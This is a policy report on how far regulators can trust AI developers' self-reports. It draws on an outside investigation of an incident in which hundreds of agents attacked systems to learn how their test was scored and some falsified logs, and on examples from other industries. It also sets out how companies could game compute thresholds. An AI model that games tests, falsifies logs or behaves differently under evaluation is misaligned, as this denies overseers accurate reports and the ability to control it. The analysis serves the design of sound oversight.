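Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case comes from OpenAI and from one outside investigation. OpenAI invited METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and the firm Redwood Research to examine the case. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. Their findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which is 91 pages long according to Fortune (2026). The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

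OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the team read are from 7 July or later. The scope did not include the early signals in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or the company's internal investigation and planned remedies. The team also did not check OpenAI's technical report. Their work is therefore evidence of what the agents did, but it does not independently confirm who at OpenAI noticed what and when. The public still has to rely on the company's own account for that.

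Within that scope, the team had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. From these they concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking for information about how their test was scored. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs.

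The team also tested whether the data were complete. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which the team already had. The team then drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the data covered a bit over 90 per cent because parts of many transcripts were missing.

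This is a good method that an authority could copy, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that a sample of 100 is small. Even if every sampled message had a match, up to 3 per cent of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files, or about 1,900, could still have lacked one, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The second, more serious weakness is that both the board and the transcripts came from OpenAI, so the check would not reveal anything missing from both. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the computers it ran on. The team thought it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages but could not rule it out.

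In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, the team found places where an agent had falsified the log to show a different command from the one it ran. These were all small experiments and easy to spot, but the team could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. A company whose model has tampered with the log might file a false report in good faith. Hoefer notes that US agencies asked developers in October to keep tamper-resistant logs, which would help.

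There was so much text that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They found no case of it lying but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except in the places they mark. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced their judgment during editing. They stand by their findings, and there is little reason to doubt the main ones. The arrangement is weaker as a model for oversight, because the company under investigation chose the period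 and controlled the data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models and analyse their training data.

### Why the cases give no rate of under-reporting

METR has collected 44 cases in which agents built by large AI companies defied their users, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder. The list cannot be used to work out what share of all incidents the companies reported themselves, because it contains only incidents that surfaced. No one knows how many others developers found and kept quiet about, or how many nobody found. CNA noted in September that the United States had no broad legal requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete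 harm, so a company that stayed silent about such behaviour did not necessarily break any law.

The timing of the disclosures is also misleading, because they cluster after July while the events go back at least to April. Part of the increase came from companies searching harder for incidents, as OpenAI did when it found the Medicare case. A developer that searches its old logs will look worse for a while than one that doesn't.

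The delays in the table are probably too short for the same reason. At the end of October, a listed incident from July can have a delay of four months at most. One that takes a year to come to light will not enter the list until 2027. An average of the known delays therefore leaves out the slowest cases, and the bias is strongest for recent events. Comparing lists from two independent sources can sometimes give an estimate of the unseen cases, but the sources here influenced one another, since the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI's own search. That search is still going on. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

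## What self-reported data has been worth in other industries

The share of AI incidents that companies report is unknown, but in other industries researchers have compared self-reports with an independent measure, for instance by sending a second team to measure the same chimney. Researchers tend to do this where they already suspect a problem, so the cases below probably exaggerate how often self-reports are wrong. The cases are better evidence of what makes self-reports inaccurate and what has corrected them.

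### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants must file an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays an auditor, who measures pollutants in its air and waste water and sends the results to the state regulator. The scheme had decent safeguards on paper: the regulator could strike off auditors for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

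*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two regions. For a random half of the plants, they assigned the auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of these auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how close their readings were to the colleges', with the most accurate half earning 52,500 rupees and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

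Late in the second year, the colleges also measured a sample of plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported 7 per cent of particulate readings as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share to roughly 5 per cent. Plants under the new rules also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

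Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This is encouraging for AI, where few organisations can evaluate a frontier model and a regulator could not easily replace them.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, auditors who are paid a higher fee can still take side payments if no one repeats their measurements, and repeat measurements help less if plants can still choose an auditor known to be lenient.

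The reform also did not make reporting more complete. Between 26 and 36 per cent of the plants filed no audit in a given year, with no significant difference between the two groups. Some had closed or said they were exempt, while others risked the penalty for not filing.

### Automatic monitors in China and the United States

Continuous emissions monitors sit in a plant's chimney and record the concentration of a pollutant automatically, without an auditor. From the end of 2013, China required more than 14,000 firms to upload hourly readings to public websites. In July 2014, the sulphur dioxide limit for existing coal plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places, and to 50 in heavily polluted and populous "key regions".

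Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared the monitors with measurements from a NASA satellite. The satellite picks up sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so for this comparison they used only 35 relatively isolated plants. Outside the key regions, the monitors showed a fall of about 28 per cent after the deadline and the satellite a fall of about 19 per cent. In the key regions, the monitors showed a fall of about 40 per cent and the satellite none at all. (The paper gives the changes in log points, so its figure for that 40 per cent fall is 51.)

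Karplus and colleagues call this "suggestive of misreporting", which seems about right. The estimate for the key regions rests on 190 monthly observations, roughly what seven or eight plants would provide. The researchers found no rise in emissions at nearby factories that could explain the gap. But some plants may have moved production to dirtier boilers that had no monitor. If so, their data would be incomplete even if every reading was correct.

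Many plants did report their own violations. In the key regions, the share of hourly readings within the limit fell from 100 per cent to around 50 per cent after the deadline. But plants had a reason to falsify their data, since the penalties for doing so had historically been lower than those for exceeding the limit. Gaps in the data were also suspicious, because plants in the key regions reported much better compliance after a few weeks of missing readings.

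The United States has used the same kind of monitor since the 1990s in its Acid Rain Program, under which power plants need a tradable permit for every ton of sulphur dioxide they emit. Because under-reporting would save a plant money, operators must calibrate the monitors daily and regularly test them against a separate reference method. When a monitor fails, the operator must fill the gap with a deliberately high figure, which rises as more data go missing. A plant that emits more than its permits allow pays an automatic fine for each excess ton and must give up future permits. In 2011, NASA reported that sulphur dioxide levels measured by satellite near large coal plants in the eastern United States had fallen by nearly half since 2005, which confirmed the decline seen on the ground.

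An AI authority could copy the rule on missing data rather than accept "N/A", which the EU's documentation form sometimes allows for energy use. For training compute, it could assume that all the chips ran at peak speed for the whole period. The 16,000 chips in the earlier example ran for 69 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If the developer declared no utilisation figure, the authority would record 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10^25, which would give the developer a good reason to find the missing figure.

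### Methane figures based on averages

Reported figures can also be badly wrong even when nobody is lying. The US Environmental Protection Agency calculates much of the oil and gas industry's methane emissions from emission factors, which are averages such as the amount a typical gas well leaks. If the averages are wrong, honest counts of wells and equipment still produce a wrong total.

MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) measured methane from the air over 12 basins for *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*. The areas they measured produced 70 per cent of the country's onshore oil and gas in 2023. They estimated that the industry emitted about 7.9 million tonnes of methane a year in those areas, roughly five times the EPA's figure of 1.6 million tonnes.

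The EPA attributes another 6.1 million tonnes to the rest of the onshore industry, which accounts for only 30 per cent of production. If that figure is right, the national onshore total would be 14 million tonnes instead of 7.7 million, or 1.8 times the official figure rather than five times. MacKay and colleagues think the gap may come partly from emission factors that don't suit every basin.

MacKay and colleagues' figures are limited because each flight covered about two hours in the daytime, and the EPA figures were for 2020, three years before the flights. Still, other measurements of the same areas broadly agree with theirs. A Stanford study published in *Nature* in 2024 used nearly a million aerial measurements and found that almost 3 per cent of the gas produced was lost, against the EPA's roughly 1 per cent, according to Gas Outlook. MacKay and colleagues found a loss of 1.6 per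 cent in their areas, against the EPA's 0.4 per cent. Both studies found losses several times the EPA's estimates, though the regions differ too much to compare the percentages directly.

Results from MethaneSAT, a satellite mission backed by the Environmental Defense Fund, suggest that poor averages explain much of the problem. Across 45 oil and gas regions worldwide, measured emissions were 50 per cent higher than in the inventories. They were three times higher in basins where gas made up at least a fifth of the energy produced, but 30 per cent lower in basins that produced mainly oil. Companies hiding their emissions would be unlikely to overstate them in the oil basins. AI developers could make similar honest errors when reporting their training compute while each uses its own counting method.

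The methane case also shows how easily governments and accidents can interrupt the data. MethaneSAT lost contact with its satellite in June 2025, after about a year of measurements. The EPA has postponed the deadline for companies' 2025 greenhouse gas reports to March 2027 and is still considering a proposal to end most of the reporting programme, which covers more than 8,000 facilities (National Law Review, *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again*, 2026). In October 2026 the EPA also proposed to abolish a scheme under which certified outsiders report very large leaks and operators must investigate them (National Law Review, *EPA Proposes Revisions to Oil and Gas Methane Standards*). One government could therefore remove both the companies' reports and a cross-check on them. An international system for AI would need at least some data that no single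 government can cut off.

### Volkswagen's tests and the banks' estimates

Volkswagen's emissions results were accurate measurements, but of cars that behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. In the United States, carmakers test their own new models and submit the results to the EPA. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised the standard test from signs such as a steering wheel that didn't move, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One of the two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. After the researchers published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen offered regulators technical explanations for more than a year before it admitted to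 the software in September 2015.

The official test was easy to cheat because carmakers knew exactly what it would involve. AI developers would also declare test results, and a model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test, even if its developer didn't intend it to. An authority should therefore want some results from tests the developer has not seen, run under conditions close to real use.

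LIBOR, for decades the reference interest rate for a vast number of loans and derivatives, was calculated from banks' own estimates. Every working day, a panel of large banks stated what they thought they would have to pay to borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest, which protected the rate from one outlandish estimate but not from many banks with the same motive. During the financial crisis, a high estimate made a bank look weak, so several banks gave low ones. Traders also asked colleagues to shift the estimates slightly to profit on their own bets. In June 2012, Barclays agreed to pay about $450 million to British and American authorities, and other banks later paid more.

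In 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* compared the borrowing rates that banks estimated for LIBOR with the price of insurance against the banks' default. Some banks' estimates were far lower than the insurance prices suggested. This was a good reason for suspicion but not proof, since borrowing rates and insurance prices measure different things, and the proof came later from the banks' emails and chat messages. The main American replacement for LIBOR uses the interest rates of actual overnight loans.

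The lesson for AI is that declarations should, wherever possible, cover facts that leave a record. Inspectors can later check a company's reported chip count against invoices. They will find it much harder to refute the company's judgment that an event did not "materially" increase a catastrophic risk, which is the kind of judgment California's law requires.

### Workplace injuries and the two-list estimate

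Researchers often can't measure the true number of events such as injuries, but they may have a second list to compare with the reported one. US employers log their workers' injuries and illnesses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers to estimate the national total. In a 2006 paper, Rosenman and colleagues compared the survey's cases in Michigan for 1999 to 2001 with four other databases, including workers' compensation claims. They calculated that the national system missed 61 per cent of the cases. The figure rose to 68 per cent when they also estimated the cases in none of the databases.

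The simplest way to estimate such unseen cases uses two lists:

total cases ≈ (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists

Suppose an employer's log contains 60 injuries, hospital records contain 50, and 30 injuries appear in both. The log includes 30 of the hospital's 50 cases, or 60 per cent. If it also includes 60 per cent of all injuries, its 60 entries imply a total of 100. The two lists together contain 80 different injuries (60 + 50 − 30), so about 20 are on neither.

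This works only if the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't make an injury more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, serious injuries are more likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 injuries, half of them serious, and each list catches 80 per cent of the serious ones and 20 per cent of the minor ones. Each list then has 50 cases, and about 34 appear on both. The formula gives 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74, which is a quarter too low. If researchers fail to match two records of the same injury, the overlap looks too small and the estimate comes out too high.

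An AI authority could estimate the total number of incidents by comparing those companies report with a list compiled from victims, researchers and compute providers. The estimate would leave out incidents that left no trace outside the company, since these could never be on the second list. It would also be too low if a researcher's publication prompted the company to report the same incident, so the authority should record which report came first. With few incidents, a single match can change the estimate a lot. If the lists have 12 and 10 incidents, an overlap of three gives an estimate of 40, and an overlap of two gives 60.

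### Undeclared uranium and undeclared gas

Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites, and the declared material they measured largely matched the records. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, partly at a research centre they visited. After the war, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors far wider access, and with the help of foreign intelligence they uncovered the programme within months.

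The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take swabs to look for traces of uranium. A state with a secret programme therefore has to keep many more declarations consistent with the lie. The closest equivalent in AI would be to make companies declare chip orders, data-centre construction and large electricity contracts, even if they say they are not training anything.

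Scientists found evidence of undeclared CFC-11 production by measuring the atmosphere, without access to any site. The Montreal Protocol bans production of this ozone-depleting gas for nearly all uses, and countries had reported close to zero production since 2006. CFC-11 stays in the air for decades and breaks down at a roughly known rate, so chemists can calculate how much is being emitted from changes in its concentration. Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2018 that the concentration had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes and concluded that the likely cause was new, undeclared production.

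A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced much of the rise to eastern China, using measurements from a South Korean and a Japanese island and a model of the winds. Annual emissions there were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly because of increases in Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. Too few stations were near other possible sources to locate the rest. Global emissions fell quickly after the findings became public, but the violation had gone on for about six years before anyone could say where most of it came from. It took that long even though the gas travels across borders to stations in other countries, and a training run emits no such gas.

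### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has encouraged reporting by protecting the people who report. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. It is run by NASA, not by the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person filed a report within ten days. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes. The system has received about two million reports, many of them about near misses that the FAA might never have heard of otherwise. The reports cannot show how common these events are, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

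*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of nine safety-critical industries, cites research estimating that 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the FAA. This rate is high, but bird strikes are an easy case for self-reporting because they often leave visible evidence and are rarely the pilot's fault. Several groups also report strikes independently. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the database and added information to another 7 per cent. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

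According to Wei and Heim, few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because people are less willing to report to an agency that may fine them. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents unreported and produced data that could not be compared. It recommends combining voluntary reports with mandatory ones and reports from the public.

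In AI, a confidential channel would probably work best for individual engineers, because one engineer among hundreds might stay anonymous even where a company could not. Reports of near misses would be a natural place to start.

### What the reliable regimes had in common

| Condition | Present in | Missing in | In AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can measure the same thing | Acid Rain Program; CFC-11 | Iraq before 1991 | Mostly for chips, partly for training runs, rarely for incidents |
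| The company does not choose or pay the checker | Gujarat after the reform | Gujarat before it | Often not |
| Everyone uses one tested method | Acid Rain Program | Methane inventories; LIBOR | Not for training compute |
| Missing data cost the company something | Acid Rain Program | Chinese key regions | Rarely |
| Honest reporting costs less than hiding | Aviation reporting | Chinese key regions; LIBOR | Partly, where reports are confidential |

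The first condition matters most, because the others are hard to enforce without it. In Gujarat, paying auditors for accuracy was possible only because a second team could measure the same chimney. In Iraq, the inspectors were independent and competent, but they had no way to find what the state had not declared. In AI, computing capacity comes closest to meeting this condition, so a company's declarations of its chips deserve more trust than its declarations of incidents.

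Governments could meet the other four conditions without new technology. They could assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund, set one method for counting operations, and penalize missing data. Aviation's approach to honest mistakes would also work for AI, as long as it did not protect a company that had concealed something.

The nearest equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements for incidents would be for outside evaluators to search a random sample of a developer's logs. If they found incidents the company had missed or not reported, the authority could estimate how many more there were. The method would work well for common failures but poorly for rare ones. If one run in ten million contained a serious incident, a random sample of a million runs would have about a 10 per cent chance of including one. The evaluators would do better to sample more heavily from runs in which agents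 had internet access or were testing their hacking skills. They would also need some assurance that neither the developer nor its models had altered the logs.

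## Setting a compute threshold that is hard to game

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. A company can avoid the duty by training a smaller model, which is legal and leaves its declarations accurate. It can also train the same large model and leave some of the compute out of the total it reports. Laws differ on what counts toward the total, so two honest companies could report quite different figures for identical projects.

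### The thresholds now in law

| Law | Applies from | Training compute | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | More than 10^23 FLOP | Generates text or speech, or turns text into images or video |
| EU, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP | Developer can contest; Commission can designate smaller models |
| California | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million revenue |
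| South Korea | 22 January 2026 | At least 10^26 FLOP | Operation may pose systemic risk |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million revenue |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Extra duties above $500 million revenue |

Above 10^25 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable and therefore poses "systemic risk", unless the developer proves otherwise. The 10^23 line comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission will apply the act but don't bind developers or courts. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to play chess is above this line but isn't covered, because it can do just one thing. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission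 first proposed 10^22 but raised the figure because the smallest models among its examples came from academics and non-profit groups.

California's act covers every frontier developer but places extra duties on "large" ones, meaning those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The legislature raised that figure from $100 million while considering the bill. A company that spends billions of investors' money before it sells anything doesn't count as large. Safe Superintelligence, for example, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product.

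The first version of New York's RAISE Act might have covered such a company, because it defined a large developer by its spending on training compute, with a threshold of $100 million (A&O Shearman, *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). An amendment replaced this with California's revenue test (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). Illinois also followed California, in an act that the governor signed on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

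Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) takes the Korean figure from the ministry's notice for the decree. The system's operation must also be able to pose systemic risk, according to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company could accept the figure and still dispute the risk. The US federal government has not set a figure in law. An executive order created a voluntary scheme for frontier models and left the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

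Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's higher threshold but below all the 10^26 thresholds. An international body would learn of a new model trained with that much compute from EU regulators but not from regulators in California, where Meta is based.

### What belongs in the total

A company might report only the compute used for pre-training, the first big run, and leave out what it used on the model afterwards. California and the EU both count this later work. California's total includes fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset), reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Under the European Commission's guidelines, everything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run begins counts as part of the same model, even if it happens after release or the result is given a new name.

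Reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts a task many times, and the training program adjusts it according to how well each attempt scored. The attempts can use more compute than the adjustments. California's act names reinforcement learning but not the attempts, so a company could argue that they don't count. The Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, which should cover both. (For the 10^23 line, only compute that directly changes the parameters counts, so one model can have two correct totals.)

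Developers also train on synthetic data, which other models generate. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this data, even for samples the developer discards, so if a model writes 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company could therefore publish its synthetic data and leave the compute out of its total, although its rivals could then use the data too. Requiring developers to count the compute for all data that they or their affiliates generated, published or not, would close this gap. California's act doesn't mention synthetic data.

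In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger "parent" model. The smaller model can gain much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute, but the Commission's guidelines do not count the compute used to train the parent. California has no explicit rule on distilled models either, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. This also affects incident reporting, because California requires developers to report incidents only for models above the compute threshold and encourages them to report the rest. A company could keep a huge parent model in-house, sell a distilled version that took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, and perhaps never have to report incidents involving that version.

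The first version of New York's act covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for them cost more than $5 million. The amended act omits this rule, which is a pity because the rule avoids counting the parent model's training again for every smaller model, and the developer only has to declare which model was the parent.

Whether the compute from a failed run counts depends on what the developer does next. If it restarts a crashed run from a saved copy, the compute up to that copy helped make the final model and should count. If it starts again from scratch, the Commission's guidelines probably exclude the failed attempt, since they exclude work that helped only through the lessons people drew from it. This exclusion is a reasonable way to measure a model, but it gives companies a reason to relabel part of a successful run as an experiment. An authority could require them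 to list failed runs separately and keep the saved copies for a year. California's law covers a developer that starts a run intending to exceed 10^26 operations, even if it stops early.

Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An Nvidia H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so a company might want to count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. The Commission rules this out by counting every floating-point operation equally. California also counts integer operations, but in the EU a company that found a way to train mainly with integers could argue that the total excludes them. Developers can also easily make a mistake when calculating the total from the hardware. If they measure utilisation against the 8-bit peak speed but multiply by the 16-bit peak, they get half the true figure. The authority should therefore ask on its form which number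 format the utilisation and the peak speed each refer to.

### Splitting the work, and estimating it early

Spreading a training run over several data centres makes it harder to detect but doesn't reduce its legal total, because the laws count compute per model. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres account for enough of their chip-hours that the remainder would be too small for a hidden run. The cluster of 16,000 chips in the earlier example could perform about 2 × 10^26 operations in a year. If its operator could account for only nine-tenths of the chip-hours, the rest could supply about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is too few for a secret run of 10^26 but twice the EU's higher threshold.

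Spreading a training run over several companies may be a better way to evade a threshold. California's act counts affiliates' revenue but does not explicitly count their compute. In AGORA's copy of the act, a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power. Two sister companies that each put 6 × 10^25 operations into the same model could both claim to be below the threshold, though a court might disagree. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closes this gap by defining a person to include a group "acting in concert". So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, at least in a version that predates the signed one. For joint projects in the EU, the consortium's coordinator is typically responsible, according to the law firm Freshfields.

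A company may also build on a model that somebody else trained. Under the European Commission's one-third rule, the company takes on a provider's duties if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company doesn't know that figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed figure would treat models of different sizes unequally. An earlier California bill used a fixed figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the California Assembly.

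The one-third limit allows large modifications to very large models. If the original took 9 × 10^25 FLOP, another company could add almost 3 × 10^25 without becoming the provider, although a new model trained with that much would be well above the EU's compute threshold. If three companies in turn each added 30 per cent of the original compute, the total would nearly double, but none would have reached the one-third limit on its own. To prevent this, the rule could count all modifications since the last declaration, whoever made them, and require each company to pass the running total on to the next.

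A company that only has to count its compute at the end of training can put off the calculation until the model is on sale. The European Commission expects an estimate before the large pre-training run starts, because developers have to reserve the chips in advance anyway. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. If the estimate is lower, they must keep tracking the total.

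The estimate may be off by 30 per cent. A developer that reported 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could have used nearly 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. The simplest remedy is to apply the threshold to the top of the range:

estimate × 1.3 > 10^25

Any estimate above about 7.7 × 10^24 would then require a notification.

### The same project above and below 10^26

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 22 trillion tokens, which takes 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some of those tokens are synthetic. An older model with 400 billion parameters wrote 25 trillion tokens for the project, and the company kept the best tenth. Writing costs only about two operations per parameter and token, because it involves no training:

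2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

The other figures in the table are invented too.

| Work | FLOP (× 10^25) | Running total (× 10^25) | California's act | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.6 | 6.6 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.8 | 8.4 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning after release | 0.6 | 9.0 | Counts | Counts |
| Synthetic data the company kept | 0.2 | 9.2 | Not mentioned | Counts |
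| Synthetic data it threw away | 1.8 | 11.0 | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Failed run, restarted from scratch | 1.5 | 12.5 | Not mentioned | Probably doesn't count |
| Training the older model | 5.0 | 17.5 | Not mentioned | Doesn't count |

On a narrow reading of California's act, the total is 9.0 × 10^25 operations and the company is not a frontier developer. The EU's method gives 11 × 10^25, which is above California's threshold because it includes compute spent on text that was not used to train the new model.

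An inspector who checked each of these figures would find nothing wrong. National authorities should therefore collect the entries behind each total, as well as the total itself. An international body could then recalculate every total by the same method, which it can't do from the totals alone.

### Evidence that people stay below thresholds

French firms with 50 or more employees have had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and meet other obligations. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching.

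*Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (2022), by Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, compared the headcounts that firms declared with payroll data. Firms clustered at 49 employees much less in the payroll data, which suggests that many had grown past that size and still declared 49. For someone who has to judge declarations, this is more worrying than firms limiting their growth, and detecting it required a second source.

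American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers split a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid the report, which is a crime called structuring even if the money was legally earned. The rules against structuring are a useful model for a compute threshold. Banks add up a customer's cash deposits over a business day, and they have to report suspicious patterns of smaller amounts. But a deposit just below the threshold is poor evidence that the money came from crime. In 2017, a US Treasury inspector general reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money for structuring, and found that about nine in ten involved legally earned funds.

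No public evidence shows that an AI developer has kept a model below a compute threshold, or underreported its compute, to avoid a duty. Companies have a motive and the rules leave them room to do it, but that justifies only suspicion. The French method wouldn't show whether they do, because it needs thousands of firms. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, and analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring. A developer may also choose a size just below the threshold because that is what its chips and budget allow. Better evidence would be an internal email showing that the developer based the size of a run on the legal threshold, or a run that stopped just short of the threshold while its chips were still reserved.

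### Whether compute is still the right measure

The main objection to compute thresholds is that they increasingly miss capable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, argued in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had made the more capable of the two models with less compute, though OpenAI hasn't published compute figures for either model. Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI could improve a model more cheaply with extra reinforcement learning than with a bigger pre-training run. Epoch also expected the next generation to need more compute again, so the reversal may have been temporary.

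DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, competed with leading models of its time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's higher threshold. Training methods also keep improving. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years, and a developer could build it without declaring anything in California. Models can also improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which doesn't count as training compute.

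The European Commission concedes that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but uses it because it is a single number that developers can work out fairly easily, even before training begins, when there is no model to test. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) similarly defend compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. This seems right for a monitoring system, whose first task is to find out which models exist. These arguments give weaker support for exempting low-compute models from all further scrutiny.

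One remedy is to add a lower threshold that requires only notification. A company might have to file a short form at 10^25 FLOP and take on the full duties at 10^26. The authority would then know about models just below the main threshold and could check whether they cluster there. Companies could still try to stay under the lower threshold, but they would gain little, since they would avoid only a form. Smaller developers would have more paperwork, and better training methods will eventually let companies train capable models below this threshold as well.

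Another approach is to count all the compute a company uses for research and training in a year. In the example above, this would include the failed run and all the synthetic data, and the company would gain nothing by moving work from one model to another. The total is also easier to compare with the number of chips the company owns or rents. This threshold would catch some companies that use a lot of compute for harmless purposes, but they could declare those purposes. Affiliates and partners would have to be counted together, or a company could stay under the threshold by splitting work among them.

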